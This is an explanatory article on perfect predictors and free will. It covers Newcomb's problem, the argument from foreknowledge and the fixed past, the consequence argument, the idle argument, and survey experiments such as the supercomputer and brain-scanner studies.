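# Perfect predictors and the sense of having no choice

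## What is a perfect predictor, and why does it seem to leave nothing to choose?

A perfect predictor is someone or something that forecasts a person's choices in advance and is never wrong. Nobody has met one, but philosophers imagine them as God, a visitor from a more advanced planet, or a machine that reads brains, to explore what happens to a choice that somebody else already knows. Most of the discussion concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick wanted to know which choice is rational, but many people who hear the puzzle object that if the predictor is never wrong, the person in front of the boxes has nothing left to choose.

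### Newcomb's problem

A person faces two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows these rules but not the forecast, and can't change what is in the boxes now. There are four possible results.

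| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a predictor who has often been right about them and people like them and, as far as they know, has never been wrong about them. The argument for one-boxing is based on that record, since people who take only the closed box nearly always find $1 million in it, while people who take both boxes nearly always get $1,000.

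The case for two-boxing is that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one option does better than the other in every possible state of the world. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) show why this argument is appealing by starting with the same two sealed boxes and no predictor, in which case there is no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Adding a predictor who has already made the prediction doesn't change what the person can now pick up.

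The predictor does not have to be anywhere near perfect for these arguments to collide. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the person makes. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*)

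The two expected values are equal when 1,000,000*p* = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). Collecting terms gives 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, so *p* = 0.5005, and one-boxing has the higher expected value once accuracy passes 50.05%. If the predictor tosses a coin, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. At 90% accuracy, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold depends on the sizes of the prizes. If the closed box could hold only ten times what the open one does, it would rise to 55%. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes even at 60% accuracy, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

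A two-boxer can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it should guide the choice. The probability *p* measures how good a sign each act is of what the closed box contains, but a sign of something need not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the closed box. The person's choice has no influence on *q*. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of *q*.

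These two ways of calculating correspond to two rules of choice. A person who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and so takes one box. A person who follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause, and so takes both boxes.

Nozick took both boxes. He returned to the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a guest column for Martin Gardner in *Scientific American*, and defended the causal way of thinking with a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One died young of a hereditary disease, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a bent for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that would be a better sign about his health. Nozick called this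 reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career cannot change who his father is. He also warned that a parallel case proves little by itself, because whatever makes one case clear and the other hard may be a reason to decide them differently. One difference is that nobody in the story has forecast what the son will decide.

If the predictor is perfect, *p* equals 1 and two of the four results no longer occur: nobody leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing. Each choice now has exactly one payoff, and at this point people start to doubt whether there are two choices.

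### How a predictor might know

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its predictions. The predictor might simply see the future, as believers have supposed that God does. Its forecast would then be like an eyewitness report made before the event. Neal excludes this possibility, and Nozick's original paper set aside any influence running backwards in time. If taking one box could cause the million to have been put there, causal reasoning would also favour one-boxing, and the two rules would no longer conflict.

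A predictor could also deduce the choice from physical law. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that could work out the entire future because it knew all the laws of nature and the state of every particle. George Fredericks, a physicist who wrote to Gardner's column, pointed out one severe practical obstacle. The predictor would have to know about every light signal that would reach the person's eyes before the choice, so it would have to collect information faster than light travels.

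The predictor might instead run a simulation of the person and see what it picks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argued that the simulation would have to be very detailed, because people can base a choice on any private whim. Aaronson's chooser recalls a childhood camp, a counsellor there and a forbidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in the three names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor who never fails has to get all of that right. One of his readers replied that only a small part of the brain may affect which box a person takes. That is plausible for most people, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for the person who counts letters. Neal also concludes that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any possible technology.

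The simplest method is to use statistics on similar people. Neal observes that philosophy graduate students surely differ from the general population in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and that it would be a coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they take both boxes. A predictor with good records could beat 50.05% this way without special equipment. But the method can never be perfect, because any given person may be an exception in the group. It can also reveal the prediction to the person choosing. Neal discusses a fictional game show in which the oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Because she knows how her fellow students choose, she can work out that the closed box is empty before she decides.

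None of these methods, except possibly foresight, would let the person *know* that the predictor is perfect. A spotless record could be due to luck. In a 2026 thread on The Philosophy Forum, *Newcomb's Paradox*, one participant contrasted a sports bettor who has won every bet so far but could lose the next one with a being who cannot lose. Neal declines to discuss the perfect case, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could be absolutely certain of facing it. The predictor's perfection is an assumption of the story, and the sense of having no choice is usually a response to that assumption.

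### Predicted, determined, fated, coerced

People who describe the sense of having no choice say that their choice is known, fixed, bound to happen, or forced on them. These are different conditions, and an act can meet one without meeting the others.

A waiter who starts making a regular customer's coffee before she orders has predicted her order. The prediction reflects what the waiter knows about her, and she still orders the coffee because she wants it.

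Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. If it is true, a man who hears rain and picks up his umbrella was determined to pick it up, and hearing the rain and wanting to stay dry helped lead him to do it. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Neither is a view about prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* distinguishes determinism by natural law from theological determinism, the thesis that God exists and infallibly knows every truth, including truths about what people will do. In Gardner's column, Nozick also separated determinism from prediction. A being who could look ahead in time might predict a choice that nothing had caused, and scientific laws might fix every event without there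 being any procedure, even in principle, for calculating what comes next.

Fatalism is the thesis that an outcome will come about whatever anyone decides or does. A passenger who decides to get off a non-stop train at the next station will pass through it anyway, so her passing through is *fated* in this sense, at least once the train is moving. Earl Conee's *Fatalism* describes fated things as "out of anyone's control, bound to be". The idea is hard even to state as a doctrine about everything. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds it barely coherent to hold that human choice has no influence and that the future will be as it will be "whatever we think or do". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers more often use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything except what they actually do. This view differs from the first because the man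 with the umbrella might have been unable to do anything else and still have picked it up because he decided to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal decision theory describes a student who reasons as if his exam result were fated. Whether he is going to pass or fail, he thinks, studying is wasted effort, so he may as well not study. His argument has the same form as the two-boxer's, but it fails because studying raises his chance of passing, whereas taking one box doesn't raise the chance that the predictor left a million in it.

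An act is *coerced* when someone secures it by force or threat, as when a robber with a knife demands a wallet. The victim may still think clearly and decide to hand it over. The robber does not need to forecast anything, and if he knew that people would give him their wallets unprompted, he would not need the knife. The predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens nobody, and nobody stops the player from taking the second box. Yet a participant in *Newcomb's Paradox* wrote that an all-knowing predictor "'forces' in a way the action of the player". The writer put "forces" in quotation marks, conceding that the word does not quite fit.

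### Three claims in one reaction

People have reacted this way since the problem was first discussed publicly. Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers of Gardner's column who had tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both and five proposed some way of cheating. The remaining 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory, and some of them argued that nearly certain predictability rules out free will and therefore choice. Nozick thought this was hard to defend, because "it appears to be the choices that are predicted". Other people start from their own freedom and conclude that the predictor is impossible. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference article, lists "I have free will, so Omega can't predict me" among people's first responses. Omega is a common name for the predictor.

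"There is nothing left to choose" can mean at least three things.

"I could not do otherwise" is a claim about alternatives. One participant in *Newcomb's Paradox* noted that an infallible predictor makes the $0 and $1,001,000 results impossible and that whatever it forecasts will happen, and concluded, "There is no choice for the player."

**"My deciding makes no difference."** This doubt is about whether a decision affects what follows. The same participant had written a few lines earlier, about winning the million, that "It has (almost) nothing to do with your present choice." That is correct about what causes the million to be in the box, since the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. People make a much bolder claim when they extend this from the money to the act, as though they would take the same boxes whatever they decided. Deciding does make no difference on the non-stop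 train, but nothing in the rules of Newcomb's problem makes the choice of boxes like that.

**"There is no point in deliberating."** A December 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, *Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter*, summarised and largely accepted the view that with a perfect predictor "all the talk of what choice you will make doesn't really make sense". A commenter distinguished between announced and secret forecasts. If the predictor announced the forecast, it would be "pretty pointless to try to apply decision theory" to the choice, but if the forecast stays secret, asking what to do is as useful as before. On that view, deliberating is still useful when someone else knows the choice in advance, as long as the chooser does not.

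The first of these claims does not entail the other two, though people tend to assert it and assume that the others follow. Given the past, the man with the umbrella may have had no alternative, but he still has it with him because he decided to take it. And someone who is offered a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note has nothing to deliberate about, but is able to take the $5 note.

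## If a prediction is certain to be right, does it follow that you have no choice?

Suppose that on Monday a perfect predictor forecasts that Ruth will take only the closed box on Tuesday. Many people conclude that she has to do so. Philosophers have argued about this step for more than two thousand years, usually with God or fate in the predictor's place. The worry doesn't depend on religion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and free will* (2004) raises it about anyone who knows what you will choose tomorrow. The simplest version of the argument contains a mistake in logic, but philosophers still disagree about a stronger version without one.

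### A slip about necessity

The simplest version runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if the predictor forecasts that Ruth will take one box, she takes one box.
2. The predictor forecast that Ruth will take one box.
3. Therefore, necessarily, Ruth takes one box.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. In premise 1, "necessarily" covers the whole if-then sentence. There is no possible situation in which the predictor forecasts one box and Ruth takes two, but that doesn't make either the forecast or the act necessary on its own. Logicians write □ for "necessarily" and → for "if ... then". With P for the forecast and A for the act, premise 1 is □(P → A). To reach the conclusion, the argument would need the far stronger claim P → □A. From □(P → A) and P, it follows only that Ruth takes one box (A). Philosophers call this mistake a scope fallacy, because it applies "necessarily" to A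 alone instead of the whole if-then sentence.

The same mistake is easy to see in other cases. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but he didn't have to stay unmarried.

A perfect predictor rules out two of the four possible results in Newcomb's problem. In one of the remaining results Ruth takes one box, and in the other she takes both. Concluding that she has no choice because the other two results are ruled out requires a further premise.

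In his *Consolation of Philosophy*, the sixth-century Roman philosopher Boethius appears as a character and complains to Philosophy, personified as a woman, that "whatever his Providence foresees will happen, must happen" (Book 5, Prose 3, trans. Richard Green, 1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anicius Manlius Severinus Boethius* sets out a common reading on which the character commits the scope fallacy. From the fact that it is impossible to know what is not so, he infers that whatever someone knows will happen will happen necessarily. John Marenbon offers a rival reading on which there is no fallacy, because knowing that an event will happen, unlike merely having an opinion about it, means judging that it is fixed. On this reading, God would be judging falsely if the event could still go either way.

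The sea battle argument in chapter 9 of Aristotle's *On Interpretation* also seems to infer necessity from truth. If someone says truly today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, it seems that nobody can prevent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument probably depends on a theory of truth rather than a simple mistake. On this theory, a statement is true now only if something about the world already makes it true. On one reading, Aristotle avoided the conclusion by denying that statements about undecided future events are true or false yet. One objection is that if someone said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the Grand National the following year, most people would say that he was right when he said it.

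Aristotle's way out would not help Ruth much either. Even if the forecast was not yet true on Monday, an infallible predictor's forecast is bound to *become* true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) shows that the argument can start from that fact.

As it stands, the short argument supports none of the three things people mean by "there is nothing left to choose". It could support "I could not do otherwise" if the forecast were also necessary in some sense, because □(P → A) and □P together entail □A. The most promising reason to think the forecast is necessary is that it is already in the past.

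### The argument from the fixed past

Cicero's *De Fato*, which H. Rackham translated in 1942, contains an ancient version of this argument, based on an astrologer's rule. If Fabius was born at the rising of the Dog Star, he will not die at sea. According to the argument, his birth is necessary because nobody can alter the past, so whatever follows from it must be necessary too. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus agreed that past truths are necessary but denied that their necessity always passes to what follows from them. He hoped astrologers would drop the "if" and say only that nobody both is born when the Dog Star rises and dies at sea. Cicero thought this was ridiculous and asked why doctors and geometers shouldn't have to talk that way too.

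The modern debate began with Nelson Pike's *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* (1965). Pike argued that, given certain doctrines about God's knowledge, no human action is voluntary if God exists. Suppose that in 1900 God believed that Jones would mow his lawn on 1 January 2000. If Jones had the power not to mow it, he had the power to make God's belief false, or to make it the case that God hadn't held that belief in 1900 or hadn't existed then. Pike argued that Jones had none of these powers. Philosophers use the name theological fatalism for the view that infallible foreknowledge of a human act makes the act necessary and therefore unfree.

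The argument also works with a predictor in place of God:

1. On Monday an infallible predictor believed that Ruth would take one box on Tuesday.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what has already happened.
3. So on Tuesday Ruth can do nothing about the predictor's having believed this.
4. Necessarily, if an infallible predictor believed that she would take one box, she takes one box.
5. If a person can do nothing about some fact, that person can do nothing about anything the fact logically entails.
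6. So Ruth can do nothing about her taking one box, and cannot do otherwise.
7. A person who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.
8. So Ruth does not act freely.

Step 4 is the harmless premise of the short argument, with "necessarily" in the right place. The key addition is step 5, the transfer principle, which extends our powerlessness over the past to the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that an argument of this kind is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises.

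The argument works only if the predictor *cannot* be wrong. It isn't enough that the predictor never is. A lecturer who knows when term begins has foreknowledge in the ordinary sense, but she could still have been wrong. If Ruth's predictor has merely never made a mistake, Ruth may have been able to take both boxes and make the prediction false, even though she didn't.

If every step of the argument is right, Ruth could not have done otherwise. But the argument gives no reason to doubt that her decision affects which boxes she takes. She may still take one box because she decided to.

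### Facts about the past that depend on the future

The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham denied that step 2 holds for the whole of the past. If a woman leaves Paris and never goes back, it is true as she leaves that she has just visited Paris for the last time, but its truth depends partly on what she does later. Philosophers call such facts soft, and facts wholly about the past hard. On Ockham's view, only hard facts are now beyond our control, and God's beliefs about the future are soft.

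Ockham's reply to Aristotle's sea battle argument is convincing. "It was true in 1900 that there would be a sea battle in 2100" means little more than that there was a year 1900 and there will be a sea battle in 2100. The past tense alone is no reason to think nobody can prevent the battle.

It is harder to show that a belief is soft. In 1967 Marilyn Adams proposed that a fact is soft if it entails something about the future, but by that test there are no hard facts, since even the fact that Jack was sitting yesterday entails that he will not sit for the first time tomorrow. John Martin Fischer added that for God's belief to be soft, the same state of God's mind would have to count as a belief that Jones will mow if he does mow, and as a different belief, or no belief, if he doesn't. Most people would say that what someone believed last week is as firmly in the past as an explosion last week.

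In 1986 Alvin Plantinga gave a short argument that God's past beliefs about what people will do are not hard facts about the past. If God exists necessarily and knows everything, then "God believed that Jones would mow" is logically equivalent to "Jones will mow". Since "Jones will mow" is plainly not a hard fact about the past, neither is God's belief. David Hunt replied that similar reasoning would reconcile free will with God's *determining* everything people do, a result that defenders of Ockham want to avoid. Plantinga's argument also doesn't apply to an ordinary predictor, because Ruth could take one box in a world where the predictor had never existed, so her act is not logically equivalent to the predictor's belief.

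Newcomb's problem makes Ockham's reply even less attractive, because the predictor acts on its forecast. By Monday night the closed box contains $1 million, and money in a box seems as clear an example of a hard fact as any. If the predictor is infallible and follows its rules, the money being there because of its forecast entails that Ruth will take one box.

### Forecasts that depend on the act

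Another reply is that an act can explain an earlier prediction of it. In the third century the theologian Origen wrote that "because something is going to take place it is known by God", and not the other way round. Likewise, if a predictor sees the future, Ruth's act explains the forecast even though the forecast came first. Andrew Law has argued that the principle in step 2 is therefore wrong. On his view, we have no power over whatever is independent of our present acts, which usually includes the past but doesn't include a forecast that those acts explain.

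Fischer and Neal Tognazzini objected that this assumes what it needs to prove. The forecast could have been different only if Ruth could have acted differently, which is the point in dispute. Patrick Todd supported the objection with a case in which God punished you yesterday for something you will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act just as foreknowledge would. But nobody can now undo the punishment, so tomorrow's act seems unavoidable. Newcomb's predictor likewise rewards a choice before you make it.

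Defenders of the dependence reply answer with time-travel stories, in which some past events depend on what people do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank alarm that sends its signal back in time, so that the police set off before the teller presses the button. It seems that she could then refrain from pressing it only if the alarm had malfunctioned and gone off by itself, and an infallible predictor never malfunctions. People's intuitions differ about whether someone in such a case still has a choice, and it is hard to see what would settle the question.

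The reply also works for some predictors and not for others. If a machine scans Ruth's brain on Monday and predicts what she will do on Tuesday, the forecast and the act both result from what she was like on Monday, so the forecast is not a result of the act. If anything takes away her alternatives, it is more likely to be the causes the machine detected than the forecast. Todd similarly suggests that whatever causes had to be in place for God to know what a person would do are most plausibly what makes that person unfree.

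Even if the dependence reply fails to save Ruth's alternatives, it weakens the idea that the forecast forces her choice. Augustine wrote that "a man does not therefore sin because God foreknew that he would sin". Hunt uses this idea to reject step 7. Suppose the argument succeeds up to step 6, so Ruth cannot take both boxes. She still takes one for her own reasons, and the forecast that rules out the alternative does not help explain why she does it. Hunt concludes that she acts freely without alternatives, so step 7 is false. A defender of the argument can reply that the need for alternatives is too basic to our moral thinking to give up because of an exotic case.

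### A past that would have been different

Plantinga also distinguished changing the past from having the power to act in such a way that the past would have been different. Changing the past is incoherent because it would require two Mondays, one on which the predictor forecast one box and another that replaced it when Ruth took both. Plantinga's alternative involves only one Monday. Ruth has the power to take both boxes on Tuesday, and if she had used it, the predictor would have forecast two-boxing that Monday. He does not need to suppose that her act would have *caused* the different forecast.

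Defenders of the fixed-past argument can accept the sentence about what would have been the case and still deny that Ruth has the power. It is true of a prisoner in a locked cell that if she were to walk out tonight, somebody would have left the door unlocked, but she still can't walk out. Pike made a similar objection to an earlier argument of Plantinga's, which appealed to a possible world in which Jones doesn't mow his lawn. Pike answered that there is also a possible world in which Jones jumps ten feet, but that doesn't give him the power to do it.

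Plantinga's distinction therefore removes one reason to think Ruth is powerless, namely that taking both boxes would require her to change what happened on Monday. It does not show that she can take both. Unlike the prisoner, she faces no locked door, but whether that makes her able to take both depends on what being able to do something requires.

### Knowledge outside time

Boethius's own answer, given by Philosophy in the dialogue, is that God is eternal and grasps all of time at once, as people grasp what is happening in front of them, so God does not foresee anything. *Free Will and God's Foreknowledge*, Standard Ebooks' summary of the dialogue's last book, compares God's knowledge to seeing something happen, which doesn't make it necessary. Philosophy distinguishes simple necessity, such as the sun's rising, from conditional necessity. Given that I see a man walking, he must be walking,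 but he was free to sit down. On the usual modern interpretation, this answer denies step 1 of the fixed-past argument, since God didn't believe anything on Monday or on any other day.

Linda Zagzebski objects that we seem no more able to affect a timeless realm than the past. If Ruth can't affect what God timelessly knows, the argument can start from that timeless knowledge instead. Boethius can answer this to some extent, because people have firm intuitions about the past and hardly any about timelessness. But Philosophy finally concedes that God's knowledge "owes nothing to things which follow on from it", which makes it hard to see how Ruth's choice could be the source of what God knows.

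Peter van Inwagen objected that a timeless God could still create a stone slab in time, inscribed with the statement that van Inwagen will answer the phone at 9:00 am on 27 May 2034. Once the slab exists, the past again contains an infallible forecast. The closed box in Newcomb's problem is like the slab, because the predictor filled it on Monday. Boethius's reply therefore doesn't help anyone whose predictor has already acted on what it knows. The reply also applies poorly to predictors that calculate. Porro points out in *How does God's Knowledge Differ from Tiresias' Oracles* that Laplace's intelligence might be part of the system it predicts, whereas Boethius's God is entirely outside it.

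### The same argument without a predictor

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, thought that even the god Apollo could foretell only events whose causes made them necessary. If he was right, a perfect predictor of Ruth's choice is possible only if something has already settled what she will do. Cicero likewise thought that the worry should be about causes. He held that those who say a true statement about the future cannot become false are only "explaining the meaning of terms", while those who believe in an endless chain of causes "rob the human mind of freewill".

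Van Inwagen's consequence argument, which he developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), is a modern argument from causes and involves no prediction. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. We have no say over what happened before we were born or over what the laws are, so we have no say over our acts. Uzquiano, in *The Consequence Argument*, calls the argument's central idea "a transfer of powerlessness".

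Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, gives the formal version. N*p* means that *p* is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Two rules govern N:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Let *H* be a complete description of the world at a time before anyone had a choice about anything, let *L* be the laws of nature, and let *A* be the statement that Ruth takes one box. The argument is then:

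1. □((*H* and *L*) → *A*), which is what determinism implies.
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *A*)), which is 1 rewritten.
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *A*)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. N*H*, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(*L* → *A*), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N*A*, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

So nobody, including Ruth, ever had a choice about whether she takes one box.

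Beta turned out to be faulty. In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample about a coin that somebody could have tossed but nobody did. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair toss come up heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing *neither* way, but somebody did, because he could have tossed it. According to *How to Make Beta Better*, van Inwagen had to revise what N means in response. Other philosophers changed the rule so that N passes from *p* to *q* only when *p* logically entails *q*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this repaired rule has no apparent counterexample, and it can replace Beta if nobody has a choice about *H* and *L* taken together. The repaired rule is also the transfer principle in step 5 of the fixed-past argument,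 so a person who rejects it to save free will from determinism can reject it for predictors too.

David Lewis gave the best-known reply in 1981. Van Inwagen had also put his argument in terms of what a person can "render false". In the example in *van Inwagen on Free Will*, a man called J did not raise his hand at a certain time. If determinism is true and J had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis accepted that a law would have failed, but he thought that "J could have rendered a law false" was ambiguous. It could mean that J could have done something such that, if he had done it, some law would have failed, or that J could have done something that would itself have broken a law or caused a breach. Lewis thought that J's freedom to raise his hand requires only the first, weaker ability, and that only the second, stronger one is incredible. Plantinga drew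 a similar distinction about the past.

Van Inwagen answered that acting freely in a deterministic world would still require the ability to perform miracles. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against that charge but argues that Lewis's own view of laws prevents him from ruling out that people have this ability. She thinks the solution is a broadly conditional account of abilities, which explains what people can do by what they would do under certain conditions. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts. They say that J would have raised his hand if he had chosen to, but that, given the past and the laws, he was not able to choose to.

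For a predictor that works by calculation, the consequence argument is the more serious threat. A machine's prediction on Monday doesn't logically guarantee what Ruth does on Tuesday, since the machine can malfunction. Her act follows only when the laws of nature and the other facts about Monday are added. If those are enough to determine her act, they would determine it whether or not anybody made a forecast, and Ruth would be no worse off than anyone else in a deterministic world. Like the fixed-past argument, the consequence argument supports only the conclusion "I could not do otherwise". The causal chain from the remote past to her taking the box can still include her wanting the million and deciding how to get it.

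### The idle argument

An ancient argument, known as the idle argument, goes further and concludes that effort is pointless. In Cicero's version, a sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would lead a life of complete inaction. Cicero noted that it works equally well if "it is fated" is replaced with "it has always been true". Aristotle had already worried that if everything happens of necessity, there would be "no need to deliberate or to take trouble".

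If it succeeded, the idle argument would support the two claims that the other arguments do not address: "My deciding makes no difference" and "There is no point in deliberating". Chrysippus replied that some facts are simple and others complex. If it is fated that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Likewise, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. The man's calling the doctor may be fated just as much as his recovery, and he may recover *because* he called. Chrysippus's term for such events, in Rackham's translation, is "condestinate", meaning that they are fated together.

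The same reply works for Ruth. Her claim that "If the forecast says one box, I will take one box whether or not I think about it" is false if the predictor foresaw that she would think about it and take one box as a result. Her thinking can still determine which boxes she takes, even though it can't change what is in the closed box.

Chrysippus's reply does not answer the stronger arguments. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), a post on the Blog of the APA, criticizes Edward Craig's encyclopedia article on fatalism for arguing "against a claim not in dispute" when it dismisses the idea that human choices have no influence on the future. A fatalist can agree that calling the doctor cures the patient and still hold that the patient had no power not to call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument but adds that fatalism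 might still create a problem for rational deliberation in some other way. The patient has a good reason to call the doctor, since the call may save his life, but it is less clear what he should make of the thought that he could not have stayed in bed instead.

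## Do people think that someone whose acts are perfectly predicted lacks free will?

Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate say that common sense supports their view. Since 2005, researchers have tested this by giving people short stories in which someone's behaviour is predictable or determined and asking whether that person acts freely. Most people say that a person is free in a story where a machine predicts that person's acts perfectly. But most also say that nobody could be fully responsible for anything in a universe where earlier events cause everything. Researchers still disagree about how well either answer reflects what people believe, because many participants seem to misunderstand the stories.

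### The supercomputer and the bank robber

*Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) presents a story based on Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. In the story, people in the next century build a supercomputer that can deduce the entire future from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195. The computer is always right, and Jeremy robs the bank.

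The participants were undergraduates who had not studied the free will problem. In early trials, some of them rejected the story as impossible because Jeremy has free will, much as some people reject Newcomb's predictor. The researchers therefore began by asking whether the story was possible. Most students said no, for reasons that ranged from the amount of data the computer would need to quantum theory. The researchers then told them to imagine that the computer existed anyway, and that Jeremy did not know about the prediction, and asked a single question about him. Other students read versions in which Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. These are the percentages who answered yes:

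| What Jeremy does | Did he act of his own free will? | Does he deserve blame (or praise)? | Could he have chosen not to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | not asked | 43% |

Each figure comes from a separate group of 14 to 22 students, so the 83% who blamed Jeremy for the robbery were 15 of 18. These groups are too small for fine comparisons, but in almost all of the pilot surveys, 70% to 85% of students judged Jeremy free or responsible. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers added that it was physically impossible for him to do anything else.

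The last column is about the claim "I could not do otherwise". Most students thought Jeremy could not have chosen to leave the child or skip his run, yet most of those who answered the free will question said he saved the child and went running freely. Some people may therefore agree with David Hunt that a person can act freely without alternatives. This is only a hint, because different students answered the two questions, and in the robbery case most thought Jeremy could have chosen not to commit the crime. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may require alternatives for blame but not for praise.

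Some students also wrote that Jeremy was free because no outside force compelled him, because he consciously decided what to do, or because the computer's prediction depended on what he decided. The last reason is close to Nozick's remark that choices are what the predictor predicts.

Nozick pointed out that being predictable is not the same as being determined, so the students could have accepted the computer's perfect record without noticing that the laws of nature fix what Jeremy does. Their answers would then be good evidence about perfect prediction but not about determinism. To make determinism more obvious, the researchers wrote another story, this time without a forecast. Identical twins Fred and Barney grow up in different families, in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps the money because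 his family taught him to value money above all else, and Barney returns it because his family taught him to value honesty. Of the 34 students who answered the question about free will, 76% said that both men acted freely. In another group, 60% blamed Fred and 64% praised Barney.

*Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) added a third story, about a universe that starts again and again from the same conditions, with the same laws, so that everyone makes the same decisions every time. Most participants again judged that people in a determined world could be free and responsible.

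### A scanner that reads decisions

Newcomb's predictor is usually supposed to know something about the player rather than the state of the whole world before the player was born. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, ran three experiments on a predictor of that kind, a future brain scanner that reveals every decision before the person is aware of making it. Nahmias and Thompson describe the scenario in full in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*. A woman called Jill wears the scanner, a lightweight cap, for a month. On election day, before she is aware of deciding, neuroscientists predict from the scan that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. They cannot alter her brain activity.

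After excluding students who failed simple checks, Nahmias and Thompson had answers from 122 students. Of the 122, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, 90% that she was responsible for her vote, and 87% that what she did during the experiment was up to her. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if this technology existed. The students found the scanner more plausible than Jeremy's readers had found the supercomputer, with 80% thinking it could exist one day. It is therefore unlikely that most of them called Jill free just because they thought the predictor was impossible.

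In another version, which 166 people read, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing, and they changed her vote for Governor. This reversed the result, with about 80% saying that she lacked free will when the scientists altered her brain activity and 74% saying that she was not responsible. Even the possibility of interference had some effect. 74% said that Jill freely made the decision the scientists had left alone, compared with 91% in the version where they could only watch.

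Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter concluded that most people do not see prediction from brain activity as a threat to free will unless it also makes them worry about manipulation. They got similar results when the perfect predictions came from mind-readers instead of brain scanners, so people's answers do not seem to depend on thinking of the mind as physical.

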